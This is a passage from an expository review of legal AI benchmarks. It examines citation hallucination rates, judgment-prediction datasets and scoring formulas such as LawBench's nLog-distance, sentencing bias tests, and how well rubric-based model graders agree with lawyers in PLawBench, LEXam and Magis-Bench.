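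The study's distinction between invented and unsupported citations is still useful because a lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the claim. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, by a different judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that its link worked. Magesh and colleagues think the search retrieved the case because one party was called Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times.

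Newer models still invent citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted those that pointed to no case or to a case with a different name. The rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but it was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At 6.57%, if errors were independent, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one bad citation.

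The increase may reflect a change in which cases the models cite rather than weaker legal knowledge in the newer model. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, while later models cite more cases per document and more obscure ones, which are harder to recall and to check. Invented citations still harm courts. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings that contain them, and the number is growing each year.

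They also tested whether AI could catch the errors. They assembled 1,300 passages, mostly from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and planted mistakes in half the brief excerpts. Some citations pointed to no case, while others had the wrong page, an altered quotation or a distorted holding. GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Some of those may have been real mistakes by the original lawyers, since the same system found several in other old briefs.

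Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch, and GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them. Limited access was part of the problem, because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed reports. People without a lawyer have the same difficulty, since they rarely subscribe to the commercial databases.

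## Measuring judgment prediction

Lawyers look up earlier decisions partly to predict how a court will rule in a new case. In a judgment prediction test, a model reads a description of the facts and predicts the articles of law, the charge, the sentence or the outcome. The answer key takes little work to produce because courts have already decided the cases. LawBench's four judgment prediction tasks all use the same collection of Chinese criminal judgments.

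### The CAIL2018 collection

Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built the CAIL2018 collection from 5,730,302 documents on the Chinese courts' public website. Chinese judgments follow a standard layout, so a program could copy the section on the facts and extract the law articles, charge and prison term from the section on the result. One entry pairs the facts about a defendant named Hu with Article 234 of the Criminal Law, a charge of intentional injury and a prison term of 12 months.

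The team kept only cases with a single defendant, 2,676,075 in total, because cases with several are much harder to predict. It removed charges and articles with fewer than 30 cases, such as the charge of insulting the national flag. It also removed the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, which don't belong to particular charges. These include the rules on attempted and discontinued crimes and on surrendering to the police. The correct article in CAIL2018 for the exam question about the harmless poison would therefore be just the one on homicide.

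The remaining cases are spread very unevenly across 183 articles and 202 charges. The ten most common charges account for 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest for 0.12%. A small neural network trained on the data predicted the right charge in 97.6% of the test cases, but its recall, averaged over all charges, was only 21.4% because it missed most cases of the rare charges.

The collection was used in a 2018 competition. According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), the organisers collected 35,922 new judgments for the last round after the entrants had submitted their final programs, so no program could have been trained on those cases. LawBench lacks this protection because it took its items from the published collection five years later.

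### What each prompt gives away

*LawBench* splits a criminal judgment into predictions of the article of law, the charge and the prison term, in the order judges are supposed to decide them. The paper's descriptions of the tasks don't quite match its printed examples.

| Task | The model predicts | Supplied, according to the description | Supplied in the printed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1 | Articles | Facts | Facts, charge |
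| 3-3 | Charge | Facts, article number | Facts |
| 3-4 | Prison term | Facts, article number, charge | Facts, charge |
| 3-5 | Prison term | Facts, article text, charge | Facts, charge, article number and text |

The extra information matters because most Chinese charges belong to a single article. A model given either "theft" or "Article 264" can supply the other from memory alone. The printed example of article prediction is a little harder. In it, a man named Zhang owes 14,974.52 yuan on a credit card and ignores two demands for payment. The prompt gives the charge as fraud, which on its own would suggest Article 266, but the answer is Article 196, on credit card fraud.

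Supplying the earlier steps also prevents an error in one task from affecting the next. A model that mistakes embezzlement for theft in the charge task is still given the correct charge in the term task.

The wording of the facts reveals more of the answer. In the printed charge item, a man named Ren "fabricated a fictitious traffic accident" to deceive an insurance company, and the answer is insurance fraud. In a prison-term item, a former local official named Yang "took advantage of his position" to use village money for his eyeglass factory. That phrase is close to the legal definition of the offence, so whoever wrote the facts had already decided the point that distinguishes embezzlement from theft. No item requires the model to decide whether the defendant is guilty, which is a separate stage in the Korean proposal described earlier.

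Even so, the models of 2024 did poorly on the first two predictions, with GPT-4 scoring 52.47 on articles and 41.99 on charges. It recognised theft and robbery but had trouble with less common offences such as illegal logging and insurance fraud. The scoring rule probably lowered the charge scores too. The program searches the reply for every charge on its list, and the Chinese name for insurance fraud contains the word for fraud. If ordinary fraud is on the list, a correct answer of "insurance fraud" counts as two charges and gets an F1 of 0.67.

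### The formula for prison terms

LawBench scores predicted prison terms with nLog-distance. Hu, Xiao and colleagues, whose training method for legal models came up earlier, give the official formula. With both terms in months, the score for one case is:

score = 1 − |ln(predicted + 1) − ln(actual + 1)| / ln 216

Suppose the court gave a sentence of 36 months and the model predicted 12. The natural logarithms of 37 and 13 are 3.611 and 2.565, which differ by 1.046. Dividing by ln 216, or 5.375, gives 0.195, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.805. If the scoring program can't find a prison term in the reply, the score is 0. LawBench excludes death sentences and life imprisonment, which have no length in months, so the task doesn't test predictions of the most severe sentences.

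The logarithm makes the score depend on the ratio between the predicted and actual prison terms, which is sensible because an error of six months matters more to someone facing four months than to someone facing ten years. But dividing by 5.375 makes large errors look small. To score 0, a model would have to predict no prison time where the court gave 215 months.

The 2018 competition scored prison terms much more strictly. According to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022), its score uses the same difference of logarithms but falls in steps and reaches 0 once the difference exceeds 1. The table shows what a program would score under both rules if it answered "12 months" for every case.

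| Court's sentence (months) | LawBench | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 36 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.58 | 0 |

*LawBench* says it uses each data source's official metric, but here it replaces the steps with a far more lenient scale.

### Why weak models score about 80

A program that always answers "12 months" scores at least 0.80 on every prison sentence from 4 to 37 months, and Chinese courts impose far more sentences in that range than above it. The two printed prison-term questions have answers of 10 and 4 months, so the program would average 0.90 on them.

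This explains why the scores are so close together. Of the 21 models in *LawBench*, 15 scored between 74 and 83 on predicting prison terms without the article text. StableBeluga2 scored only 16.41 on articles and 22.82 on charges, but 76.06 on terms, less than seven points behind GPT-4. The other six models scored between 1 and 67. At least one of them, Ziya-LLaMA-13B, did badly because it often replied with meaningless characters.

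Even an average of 80 on the prison-term tasks corresponds to a typical error of almost a factor of three. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes item-by-item results for benchmarks, leaves these tasks out because nLog-distance has no threshold above which a prediction counts as correct.

Giving the models the text of the article didn't help much. GPT-4 scored 82.62 without it and 81.91 with it, and five of the other seven models with detailed results also did worse with it. This is partly because the prompt limit cut the article short on some items. A more basic reason is that articles set wide sentencing ranges. In the printed example, a man named Sun climbs into a neighbour's courtyard, smashes his television and punches him. Article 245 allows detention or up to three years in prison. The court gave Sun four months, after he had compensated the neighbour and obtained his forgiveness,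 but the article doesn't specify how much weight those facts should carry.

The scoring program can also misread a correct answer. According to Hu, Xiao and colleagues, it takes the first number of months in the reply and looks for years only if it finds no months. An answer of "one year and six months" would be scored as six months. If the court had given 18 months, the score would be 0.81 instead of 1. The prompt asks for months only, so models that follow the instructions avoid this error.

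Other researchers have used a different formula under the same name. *LawBench* itself describes the logarithm of the difference between the two prison terms, whereas the official formula takes the difference between their logarithms. *Agents on the Bench* (2024), which tests a group of models acting together as a court, follows *LawBench*'s wording. Its printed formula also gives a perfect prediction 0 and larger errors higher scores. Subtracting the result from 1 would fix that, but with the official formula's divisor, predicting 12 months when the actual term was 36 would then score 0.40 instead of 0.80.

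### Newer models, and a second benchmark

Hu, Xiao and colleagues tested models from 2025 on the LawBench tasks and on *ChJGBench* (2026), a newer Chinese benchmark with 3,462 criminal, civil and administrative cases. The table gives the models' scores out of 100. The last row shows Qwen3-8B after the team gave it legal training.

| Model | LawBench: articles | LawBench: charge | LawBench: term | ChJGBench: charge | ChJGBench: term |
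|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 60.6 | 89.1 | 96.9 | 74.0 |
| Grok-4 | 84.4 | 55.3 | 88.5 | 97.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.1 | 56.1 | 88.3 | 97.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.5 | 60.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.9 | 63.7 | 82.2 | 97.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.8 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 97.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84.8 | 66.6 | 85.4 | 97.4 | 76.6 |

GPT-5.1 scores 56.1 for predicting charges on LawBench and 97.5 on the other benchmark, and the other models show similar gaps. LawBench may contain more of the rare charges, and its scoring, which searches replies for charge names, may penalise correct ones. Whatever the cause, a score of 56 on LawBench doesn't mean that a model gets the charge wrong in almost half of ordinary criminal cases.

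The prison-term results are harder to interpret, because the three best of the six general models on LawBench are the three worst on ChJGBench. The two benchmarks use different cases and formulas, so a court couldn't tell from these results which model predicts prison terms best.

Neither score for the length of the prison term accounts for whether the court suspends it, which is one of the most important parts of a sentence. Hu, Xiao and colleagues describe a man who sold gasoline without a licence, then later surrendered and pleaded guilty. The court sentenced him to eight months, suspended with a year's probation, so he could go home. DeepSeek-R1 proposed 18 months in prison with no probation. That answer would score 0.86 under LawBench's formula. ChJGBench's extraction rules likewise record the length of a suspended sentence and ignore the probation period.

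### Predicting decisions that courts have already explained

Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on judgment prediction in 2023 and concluded that only about 7% of them actually predicted court decisions. In many of the others, the model read text that a court had written after deciding the case. Sorting such texts by outcome is a different and easier task, because judges write up the facts to explain the result. For example, the judgment against Sun mentions the neighbour's forgiveness because forgiveness can reduce a sentence. Before the trial, nobody would know which details in the file would end up in the judgment.

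In the Indian task that Nigam and colleagues use, for example, the model typically receives a judgment of the Supreme Court of India and labels the appeal as accepted or rejected. Even if researchers cut out the final order, the court's discussion of the arguments usually points to the result.

One reply is that better material is hard to get. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy from the text of its published judgments. They didn't have the original applications, and argued that this text could serve as a crude proxy for them. Another possible reply is that much of the Chinese data repeats the indictment, which prosecutors write before the trial. Several of LawBench's printed items begin with the prosecutors' allegations. This defence is limited, though, because the item about Sun also reports what happened between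 him and the neighbour afterwards.

A judge who has already settled the facts may want to use a judgment prediction model to check which articles apply or what sentence is usual. A description of settled facts is the right input for this use, so LawBench's tasks make more sense as tests of this kind of help than of forecasting. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty needs a forecast based on what is known before the trial, and a LawBench score is weak evidence of how good that forecast would be.

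Studies that use only information from before the decision report lower accuracies, mostly between 60% and 75%:

- In 2004, Theodore Ruger and colleagues published a test on the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. A simple statistical model with six facts about each case, such as the type of party and the court it came from, predicted 75% of the outcomes. Legal experts managed 59%.
- Daniel Katz and colleagues (2017) predicted 70.2% of the same court's outcomes from 1816 to 2015, each time using only earlier data. Over the last century of that period, their model beat a simple guess based on past frequencies by only about 5%.
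- Gil Semo and colleagues (2022) had a language model read the start of the plaintiffs' complaint in American class actions. It was right 63% of the time, and human experts 53%.

These courts and cases differ too much for a direct comparison with the 79% from Strasbourg. But using only cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Medvedeva and other colleagues found it much harder to forecast decisions from the summaries the court publishes while applications are pending than to classify its finished judgments.

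Some researchers now start from the evidence. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, have a model use the parties' evidence to predict which facts the court will accept, and then predict the judgment from those facts. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, also criticise work that begins with established facts, and test whether models can work out the facts from evidence.

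### The same crime with a different defendant

High accuracy on these datasets doesn't show that a model treats defendants fairly. *LJPCheck*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, makes this criticism of the public datasets and proposes a set of targeted tests instead. The largest study of this kind is *LLMs on Trial*, by Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025). They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and created versions that each changed only one detail, such as the defendant's sex. The changes covered 65 attributes with 161 possible values in total, producing 177,100 versions. A model sentenced each version separately, so it couldn't compare them.

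Some of the attributes concern the crime and the people involved, including the defendant's sex, ethnicity, age, education and wealth, the victim's age, and the time and place of the offence. Others concern the procedure, such as the level of the court, the judge's age, whether the defendant asked for a different judge, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The team added some attributes that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation. It left out cases where an attribute is legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

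The team tested 16 models from China, the United States and elsewhere. Most were small or medium-sized models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. The main results cover 15 of them at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The researchers measured three things:

- **Inconsistency** is the share of cases in which the sentence changed when the attribute changed. The paper puts the average at over 15% in one sentence and around 18% in the next.
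- **Bias** means that the changes go in a particular direction, for instance towards longer sentences for men. Of the 15 models, 14 showed significant bias overall.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that a model's predictions are further from the real sentences for one group than for another. Again, 14 of the 15 models showed it.

Inconsistency is the weakest evidence of unfairness because models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, so some of the changes in their answers may have had nothing to do with the attribute. The bias measure addresses this by testing for a systematic shift in the logarithm of the sentence length between versions of the same case.

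Testing many attributes also means that some will look significant by chance. With 96 comparisons and a threshold of 10%, a fair model would produce about ten false positives. Hu, Xue and colleagues therefore calculated how likely each model's number of significant results would be by chance alone. Their calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although all of them draw on the same judgments, so it probably overstates the certainty somewhat. A statistically significant shift can also be small.

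Demographic details caused more bias than other details, and details about judges stood out among the procedural ones. When the defendant's sex made a difference, models were generally more lenient to women. When household registration made a difference, they tended to be harsher to people registered in the countryside. Earlier studies had found the same patterns in human judges' decisions. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one.

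The level of the court was among the attributes with the most bias. Higher courts in China usually try the more serious cases, so a model trained on judgments may have learned to expect longer sentences there. That is reasonable when predicting a sentence, but it would be unjust to give someone a longer sentence for the same facts because a higher court heard the case.

The models were also inaccurate. On average, their predicted sentences differed from the real ones by 64.9 months, or more than five years. The average percentage error was 219%, from which the researchers conclude that the models were generally several times harsher than the courts. The figure doesn't quite show that, because a minority of cases could account for it. A prediction that is too low can be off by at most 100%, so some predictions must have been far too high, but not necessarily most of them. LawBench's formula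 would hide much of this error. A model that predicted 101 months for a 36-month sentence would be off by 65 months and still score 0.81.

Newer models were not significantly less biased than older ones, and larger models were not less biased than smaller ones. The one DeepSeek reasoning model in the study was not significantly less biased than the others. These findings don't cover the leading models of 2026. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues apply a similar test to labour disputes, adding social media sentiment to see whether public opinion changes a model's decision.

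### Are past judges the right standard?

*LLMs on Trial* found that the models with more accurate predictions were also more biased. This is only a correlation across a few models, but it has an obvious explanation. If judges have been harsher to people from the countryside, a model that learns this will predict the judges' sentences more accurately. A benchmark that measures agreement with past sentences will then give the more biased model a higher score.

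Past sentences are also inconsistent. Wu (2025), in *Reducing Judicial Inconsistency through AI*, points out that similar cases in China can end differently because regions vary in their policies, enforcement standards and staff competence. The best-known measurement of inconsistency is a 1974 American study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, in which 50 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 20 defendants. In an extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years to twenty. LawBench's formula would give either of those two proposals 0.65 if the other were the correct answer, which is below the average score of most of the models.

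That is the most extreme pair from one old study, but it shows why a score for prison terms needs a human comparison. Suppose two Chinese judges with the same file typically differed by a factor of 1.5. A judge would then score about 0.92 against a colleague, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.89 would be close to the best that anyone could do. If judges differed by only a tenth, the model would still have a lot of room to improve. LawBench has no figure for how much judges differ, so nobody can say how close 0.89 is to the best possible score.

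Some answers are also out of date, as in other legal benchmarks. In December 2018, China's highest court and prosecution office raised the minimum amount for credit card fraud by overspending from 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. Zhang, who owed 14,974.52 yuan in LawBench's printed example, would no longer have committed that crime.

A defence lawyer who wants to know what sentence to expect needs a forecast of what judges really do, including their habits and prejudices. Recent decisions are the right standard for testing that forecast. A judge who asks a model what sentence would be right needs something other than a forecast, because even an accurate one could pass on an injustice as if it were the law.

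To test a model for use by judges, researchers could give the same case file to several judges and accept any sentence within the range they propose. That would keep one unusual decision from becoming the answer key, but it would cost far more than copying sentences from a website and wouldn't remove a bias the judges share. Changing the defendant's sex or household registration, as Hu, Xue and colleagues did, can expose such a bias even when no one knows the right sentence. A rubric for the model's written reasons could also show whether it relied on facts that the law allows it to consider.

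## Grading legal reasoning in written answers

In one *PLawBench* question, a buyer pays 50,000 yuan for machines sold as servers, which both sides know are for mining cryptocurrency. The seller delivers the wrong model of machine and refuses a refund, and the test-taker must decide whether a court should order the seller to return the money with interest. One language model answered that the contract was valid and the seller had broken it, so the buyer should get everything back. According to the answer key, the contract was void because China restricts this trade. The seller must return the money for that reason, but the interest needs a separate analysis because both sides share the blame for the illegal deal. A benchmark that checked only whether the language model ordered a refund would have missed the mistake.

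For this reason, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* that researchers should test the reasoning as well as the result. But reasoning is much harder to mark than results. In *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three Swiss lawyers mark the same 50 exam answers from 0 to 10, with reference answers to consult. On average, any two lawyers' marks for the same answer differed by almost two points.

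### A five-point rubric

A rubric makes marking more consistent by dividing a good answer into points, each with its own marks. Take Chen's loan to Wei again, and suppose Chen did nothing to collect the money before he sued in November 2024. The question is whether Wei's sister, the guarantor, has to pay. Here are two short answers:

- **Answer A:** "No. She is only a general guarantor, so Chen has to enforce a judgment against Wei before he can turn to her."
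- **Answer B:** "No. The note sets no period for the guarantee, so it ended six months after the loan fell due, in September 2024. Chen had approached neither Wei nor his sister by then, so it doesn't matter which kind of guarantee she gave."

| Point (one mark each) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The note doesn't specify the kind of guarantee, so it is a general one | ½ | 0 |
| The note sets no period, so the guarantee lasts six months from the due date | 0 | 1 |
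| The loan fell due in March 2024, so the guarantee ended in September | 0 | 1 |
| Chen took no action within that period | 0 | 1 |
| The sister owes nothing | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1½** | **4** |

Answer A reaches the right outcome, but its reason would only delay the sister's liability. If Wei had no money, the sister would still have to pay. Marking with the rubric reveals this flaw. The half mark is for naming the kind of guarantee without explaining it, and another marker might give a full mark or none.

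Answer B is sound but loses a mark because the rubric's writer assumed that a lawyer would settle the kind of guarantee first. A human marker might notice and give the mark anyway, but *PLawBench* instructs its model grader to reward only points that the answer states and the rubric lists. In Fan and colleagues' test, the model grader is instructed to penalise most departures from the professor's answer unless it is certain they are correct and relevant, whereas the three lawyers were told not to penalise sound additions. Some of the professors' answers also mark a point as open where the professor knew of a disagreement, so that a good argument either way earns credit.

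### PLawBench: rubrics for practical work

*PLawBench* has 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric points. In 750 of the questions the model analyses a case, in 60 it interviews a client who has left out important facts, and in 40 it drafts a statement of claim or a defence from a client's muddled account. Thirty-nine practising lawyers and doctoral students who had passed China's legal qualification exam wrote the questions. One person wrote each case and its reference answer, another reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and senior colleagues settled disputes. The work took an average of three hours per question, or about 2,550 hours in total, which is why few benchmarks have such detailed rubrics.

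In the case analyses, a key fact or the right article earns five points, and a step of reasoning earns ten. In one case, where a company can demand 18.88 million yuan plus interest, an answer loses two of the five points for leaving out the sum and another two for leaving out the interest. Some rubrics also require the steps in a fixed order. In a copyright dispute over AI-generated images, the model gets no marks for its reasoning if it discusses whether anyone copied the images before establishing that copyright protects them. Leading models' reasoning scores were at least 6 to 8% lower under such rubrics. The order is logical, but a lawyer could reasonably start with the copying if that were the easier way to dismiss the claim.

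The rubrics for client interviews give three points for a question about a decisive fact, such as whether a person signed an IOU, and one or two for less important facts. A model that suggests backdating a contract loses all its points. In drafted documents, a model loses ten points for every wrong or outdated citation.

The table shows the percentage of available points that some of the 24 models earned on each part of the case analyses.

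| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.0 | 77.8 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.6 | 65.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5 | 91.0 | 62.8 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.8 | 67.9 | 34.5 | 15.8 |

All five models did better on the conclusion than on the reasoning, and much worse on the statutes. GPT-4o earned more than half the points for conclusions and about a third of those for reasoning.

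GPT-5.2 came first overall with 69.7%, ahead of GPT-5 with 67.8%, but its lead may be due to an error in its drafting score. For other models, the drafting score is the average of the scores for claims and defences. GPT-5.2's published drafting score is 68.6, but its scores for the two, 58.3 and 63.4, average 60.8. If those two scores are correct, its overall score falls to 67.3% and GPT-5 leads.

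### LEXam: one law school, two kinds of question

Fan and colleagues collected 340 exams from 116 law courses at the University of Zurich, in German and English. The exams cover Swiss, European and international law and supply 2,841 open questions, with model answers by the professors, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. The table gives six models' scores on the open questions and the four-option multiple-choice questions, to help show whether it matters if a model writes its answer or picks it when the questions come from the same source.

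| Model | Open questions (of 100) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.1 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 24.0 |

GPT-5 scored higher on open questions than on multiple choice, and an essay mark isn't on the same scale as a percentage of correct multiple-choice answers. These figures therefore don't support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle particularly with open questions. The rankings are more informative: the top three models are in the same order in both columns, but GPT-OSS-20B beats Gemma-3-12B by 11 points on multiple choice and loses to it by 9 on written answers. Someone choosing a small model to draft legal text could easily pick the wrong one from the multiple-choice scores.

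Multiple-choice scores also depend heavily on the number of options. Each of these questions lists several legal statements, and each option is a combination of them, such as "only the first and third are correct". Five statements allow 32 combinations. For 385 questions, the team raised the number of options from 4 to 32 without changing the statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68.6% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 58.6% to 16.0%. Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. With four options, a model that judges one or two statements correctly can often rule out the other options, but with all 32 it has to judge every statement correctly.

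### Magis-Bench: exams for Brazilian judges

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) also consists of exam questions, taken from the public competitions Brazil uses to select judges. These competitions have a multiple-choice stage followed by a written one. The benchmark uses 74 questions from the written stages of eight competitions held between 2023 and 2025, three for federal courts and five for state courts. In 58 questions the candidate analyses a legal problem, often in several parts. The other 16 require the candidate to write a judgment, half of them in civil cases and half in criminal cases. The examination boards had published rubrics, so the benchmark's makers didn't have to decide what a good answer should contain.

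In one civil case, the federal government is suing a retailer to collect 200,000 reais in payroll contributions for a national apprenticeship service. The two sides disagree about whether the government is entitled to do so, whether a federal court has jurisdiction, whether the claim has expired, whether the contributions survived the 1988 Constitution, and whether the wages they apply to are capped. The candidate must rule on every point, with reasons, and may not invent any facts. A multiple-choice question could test any one of these issues, but it couldn't show whether a model would address all five and reach a consistent ruling.

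Four models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, graded the answers of 23 models from 0 to 10. They were given the question, the rubric and the answer, but not the name of the model that wrote it. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 6.97, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 6.67 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 6.46. Qwen3-8B came last with 1.82. Civil judgments were the hardest task, with an average of 3.89 across all models, compared with 4.39 for criminal judgments and 4.68 for the analysis questions. The leading models of late 2026 weren't in the test, so the top score is out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

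The graders ranked the models in almost the same order. Kendall's tau measures this by looking at every possible pair of models:

tau = (pairs that two graders put in the same order − pairs they put in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The lowest tau between two graders was 0.897, which means they ordered 13 of the 253 pairs of models differently. The highest was 0.945, or 7 pairs. Leaving out any one grader moved none of the 23 models by more than two places.

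This is impressive, but the models differed so much in quality that most pairs were easy to rank. The top five had overlapping margins of error. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the four graders could agree and still be wrong, since all of them might reward long or formal answers or miss subtle errors of law.

As a further check, Pires and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and had it write answers to all 74 questions. The graders gave these an average of 9.957, which rules out the possibility that other answers scored low because the graders never give high marks. But answers written from the rubrics contain every expected point in recognisable form, so the check doesn't show how the graders would treat harder cases, such as a sound ruling on grounds outside the rubric or a confident ruling with a mistake in the middle. To test those, lawyers would have to mark some of the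 same answers, which Pires and colleagues name as the next step.

### Do model graders mark like lawyers?

The other two benchmarks did compare model graders with lawyers. In the Swiss study, three models graded each open answer, and the lowest mark counted. Fan and colleagues tested whether this panel could replace a human marker. They left out each of the three lawyers in turn and checked whether the panel's marks or the missing lawyer's were closer to those of the other two. The panel was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons.

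The test is easier to do well on than it seems. Fan and colleagues also tried a "grader" that gave every answer 3 out of 10 without reading it, and it did about as well as a lawyer, coming out ahead in 51% of comparisons. The lawyers' own marks varied so much that a constant low mark was often closer. The panel's 71% is still much better. All three lawyers were co-authors of the study, so a test with outside markers would be more convincing.

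*PLawBench* had at least three experts mark each answer in a sample and compared their marks with those of three candidate graders. The table shows the correlations.

| Grader | Case analysis | Drafting | Client interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |

The researchers chose Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. Its marks follow the experts' quite closely, but GPT-5.1's results show that a grader can be good at one legal task and poor at another. The drafting figures come from only 20 documents, so the differences between graders on that task mean little. The printed grading prompt for documents may also have made all three graders less accurate, since most of it is instructions for drafting a document and only the end is about scoring one.

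For comparison, each expert's marks correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with the experts' average. These figures are inflated because the average includes the expert's own marks. If all three experts spread their marks about equally, the figures imply that two experts' marks correlated at only about 0.6 with each other, and Gemini did well by that standard.

Two studies described earlier, however, found that models and human graders disagreed. DeepSeek V3's grades for Swiss headnotes barely tracked the lawyers' ratings, and GPT-4o passed three Polish judgments that the examiners failed, even though it had a marking scheme. GPT-4o's leniency may partly explain the Polish marks. On the Zurich exams it was the most lenient of four graders, 1.19 points out of 10 above the lawyers' average, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.3 to 0.4 points below it. Correlation doesn't measure leniency. A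 grader that added three points to each of the lawyers' marks would correlate perfectly with them but pass many answers that they would fail.

Without a rubric, a grader can easily mistake fluent writing for sound legal reasoning. *PLawBench* includes an answer about a couple who divorced on paper but went on living together. A model grader gave it 76.5 points out of 80 without a rubric and 49 with one. Under the rubric, the answer got full marks for its correct conclusion, but it left out why the couple had divorced, skipped a step on whether a receipt was valid, and earned only 5 of the 20 points for statutes. The researchers presumably chose a striking example, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

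A rubric that only adds marks favours long answers that cover everything. In the client interviews, a model may ask up to 25 questions and a typical rubric has about nine points, so asking more questions is a good strategy even if a real client would lose patience. Limits on length help, such as the requirement that drafted documents be between 2,500 and 3,000 characters long.

A grader can spot a citation to the wrong article if the reference answer cites the right one. In a printed Zurich question on arbitration, a model relied on Article 193 of Switzerland's Private International Law Act, while the professor's answer used Article 176. The grader identified the error from the professor's answer and gave the model 0.2 out of 1, but its comment wrongly described Article 193 as a rule on foreign awards, which are the subject of Article 194. An invented court decision that supports a correct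 point would be harder to catch, because nothing in the reference answer contradicts it. The Swiss lawyers often found plausible references to laws and decisions that didn't exist.

Language models used as graders may favor answers from their own model family. Pires and colleagues compared each grader's mark for its own answers with the other graders' marks and found little sign of this. The largest difference was for Gemini 3 Pro, which gave its own answers 0.62 points more than the other graders did, but it marked almost every model generously. But the same method hides a possible bias in a strict grader. GPT-5.1 marked the other four leading models 0.55 to 0.79 points below the average of the other three graders, and its own answers only 0.22 points below. It ranked itself third, while the other graders ranked it fourth or fifth.

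In the Swiss study, Fan and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-32B favours itself, since it marked its own answers about 11 points out of 100 higher than the two other graders did. But it marked answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, about 14 points higher, so Qwen seems to be lenient with weak answers in general. Taking the lowest of the three graders' marks corrects for both self-preference and general leniency.

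A grader that works on models' answers may not work on answers written by people. When Fan and colleagues tried their graders on human answers, the marks agreed less closely with the experts' marks than they had on models' answers. Law students write briefly under time pressure, and the team had tuned the prompt to the longer answers that models produce. Comparing a model's mark with a student's could therefore be unfair to the student.

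### Drafting whole judgments

Some benchmarks for drafting judgments avoid model graders by checking only what a program can count. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had models write complete Chinese criminal judgments from a description of the facts. The dataset has 2,505 cases, 501 of them for testing, and the average judgment has about 1,740 characters. Two law students checked each original judgment for sound reasoning, correct references and a reasonable sentence, and the dataset includes only those that both approved. The students' kappa of 0.80 is high, but it measures agreement on whether a real judgment was good enough to include, which is simpler than deciding how many marks a model's draft deserves.

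A program compares the charge, articles of law, prison term and fine in each draft with those in the court's judgment. It scores the reasons only by their similarity to the court's text. *JUSTICE* (2026), which uses the same scoring, calculates that similarity with METEOR, another measure of shared wording, and BERTScore. A draft with the right charge and sentence could therefore score well even if its reasons contradicted them. Su and colleagues found that searching statutes and earlier judgments improved the drafts, but that they could still be much better.

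*CaseGen* (2025) divides legal drafting into four parts: the defence statement, the facts found at trial, the court's reasoning and the result. It uses a model to grade them. The division makes it easier to see where a draft goes wrong.

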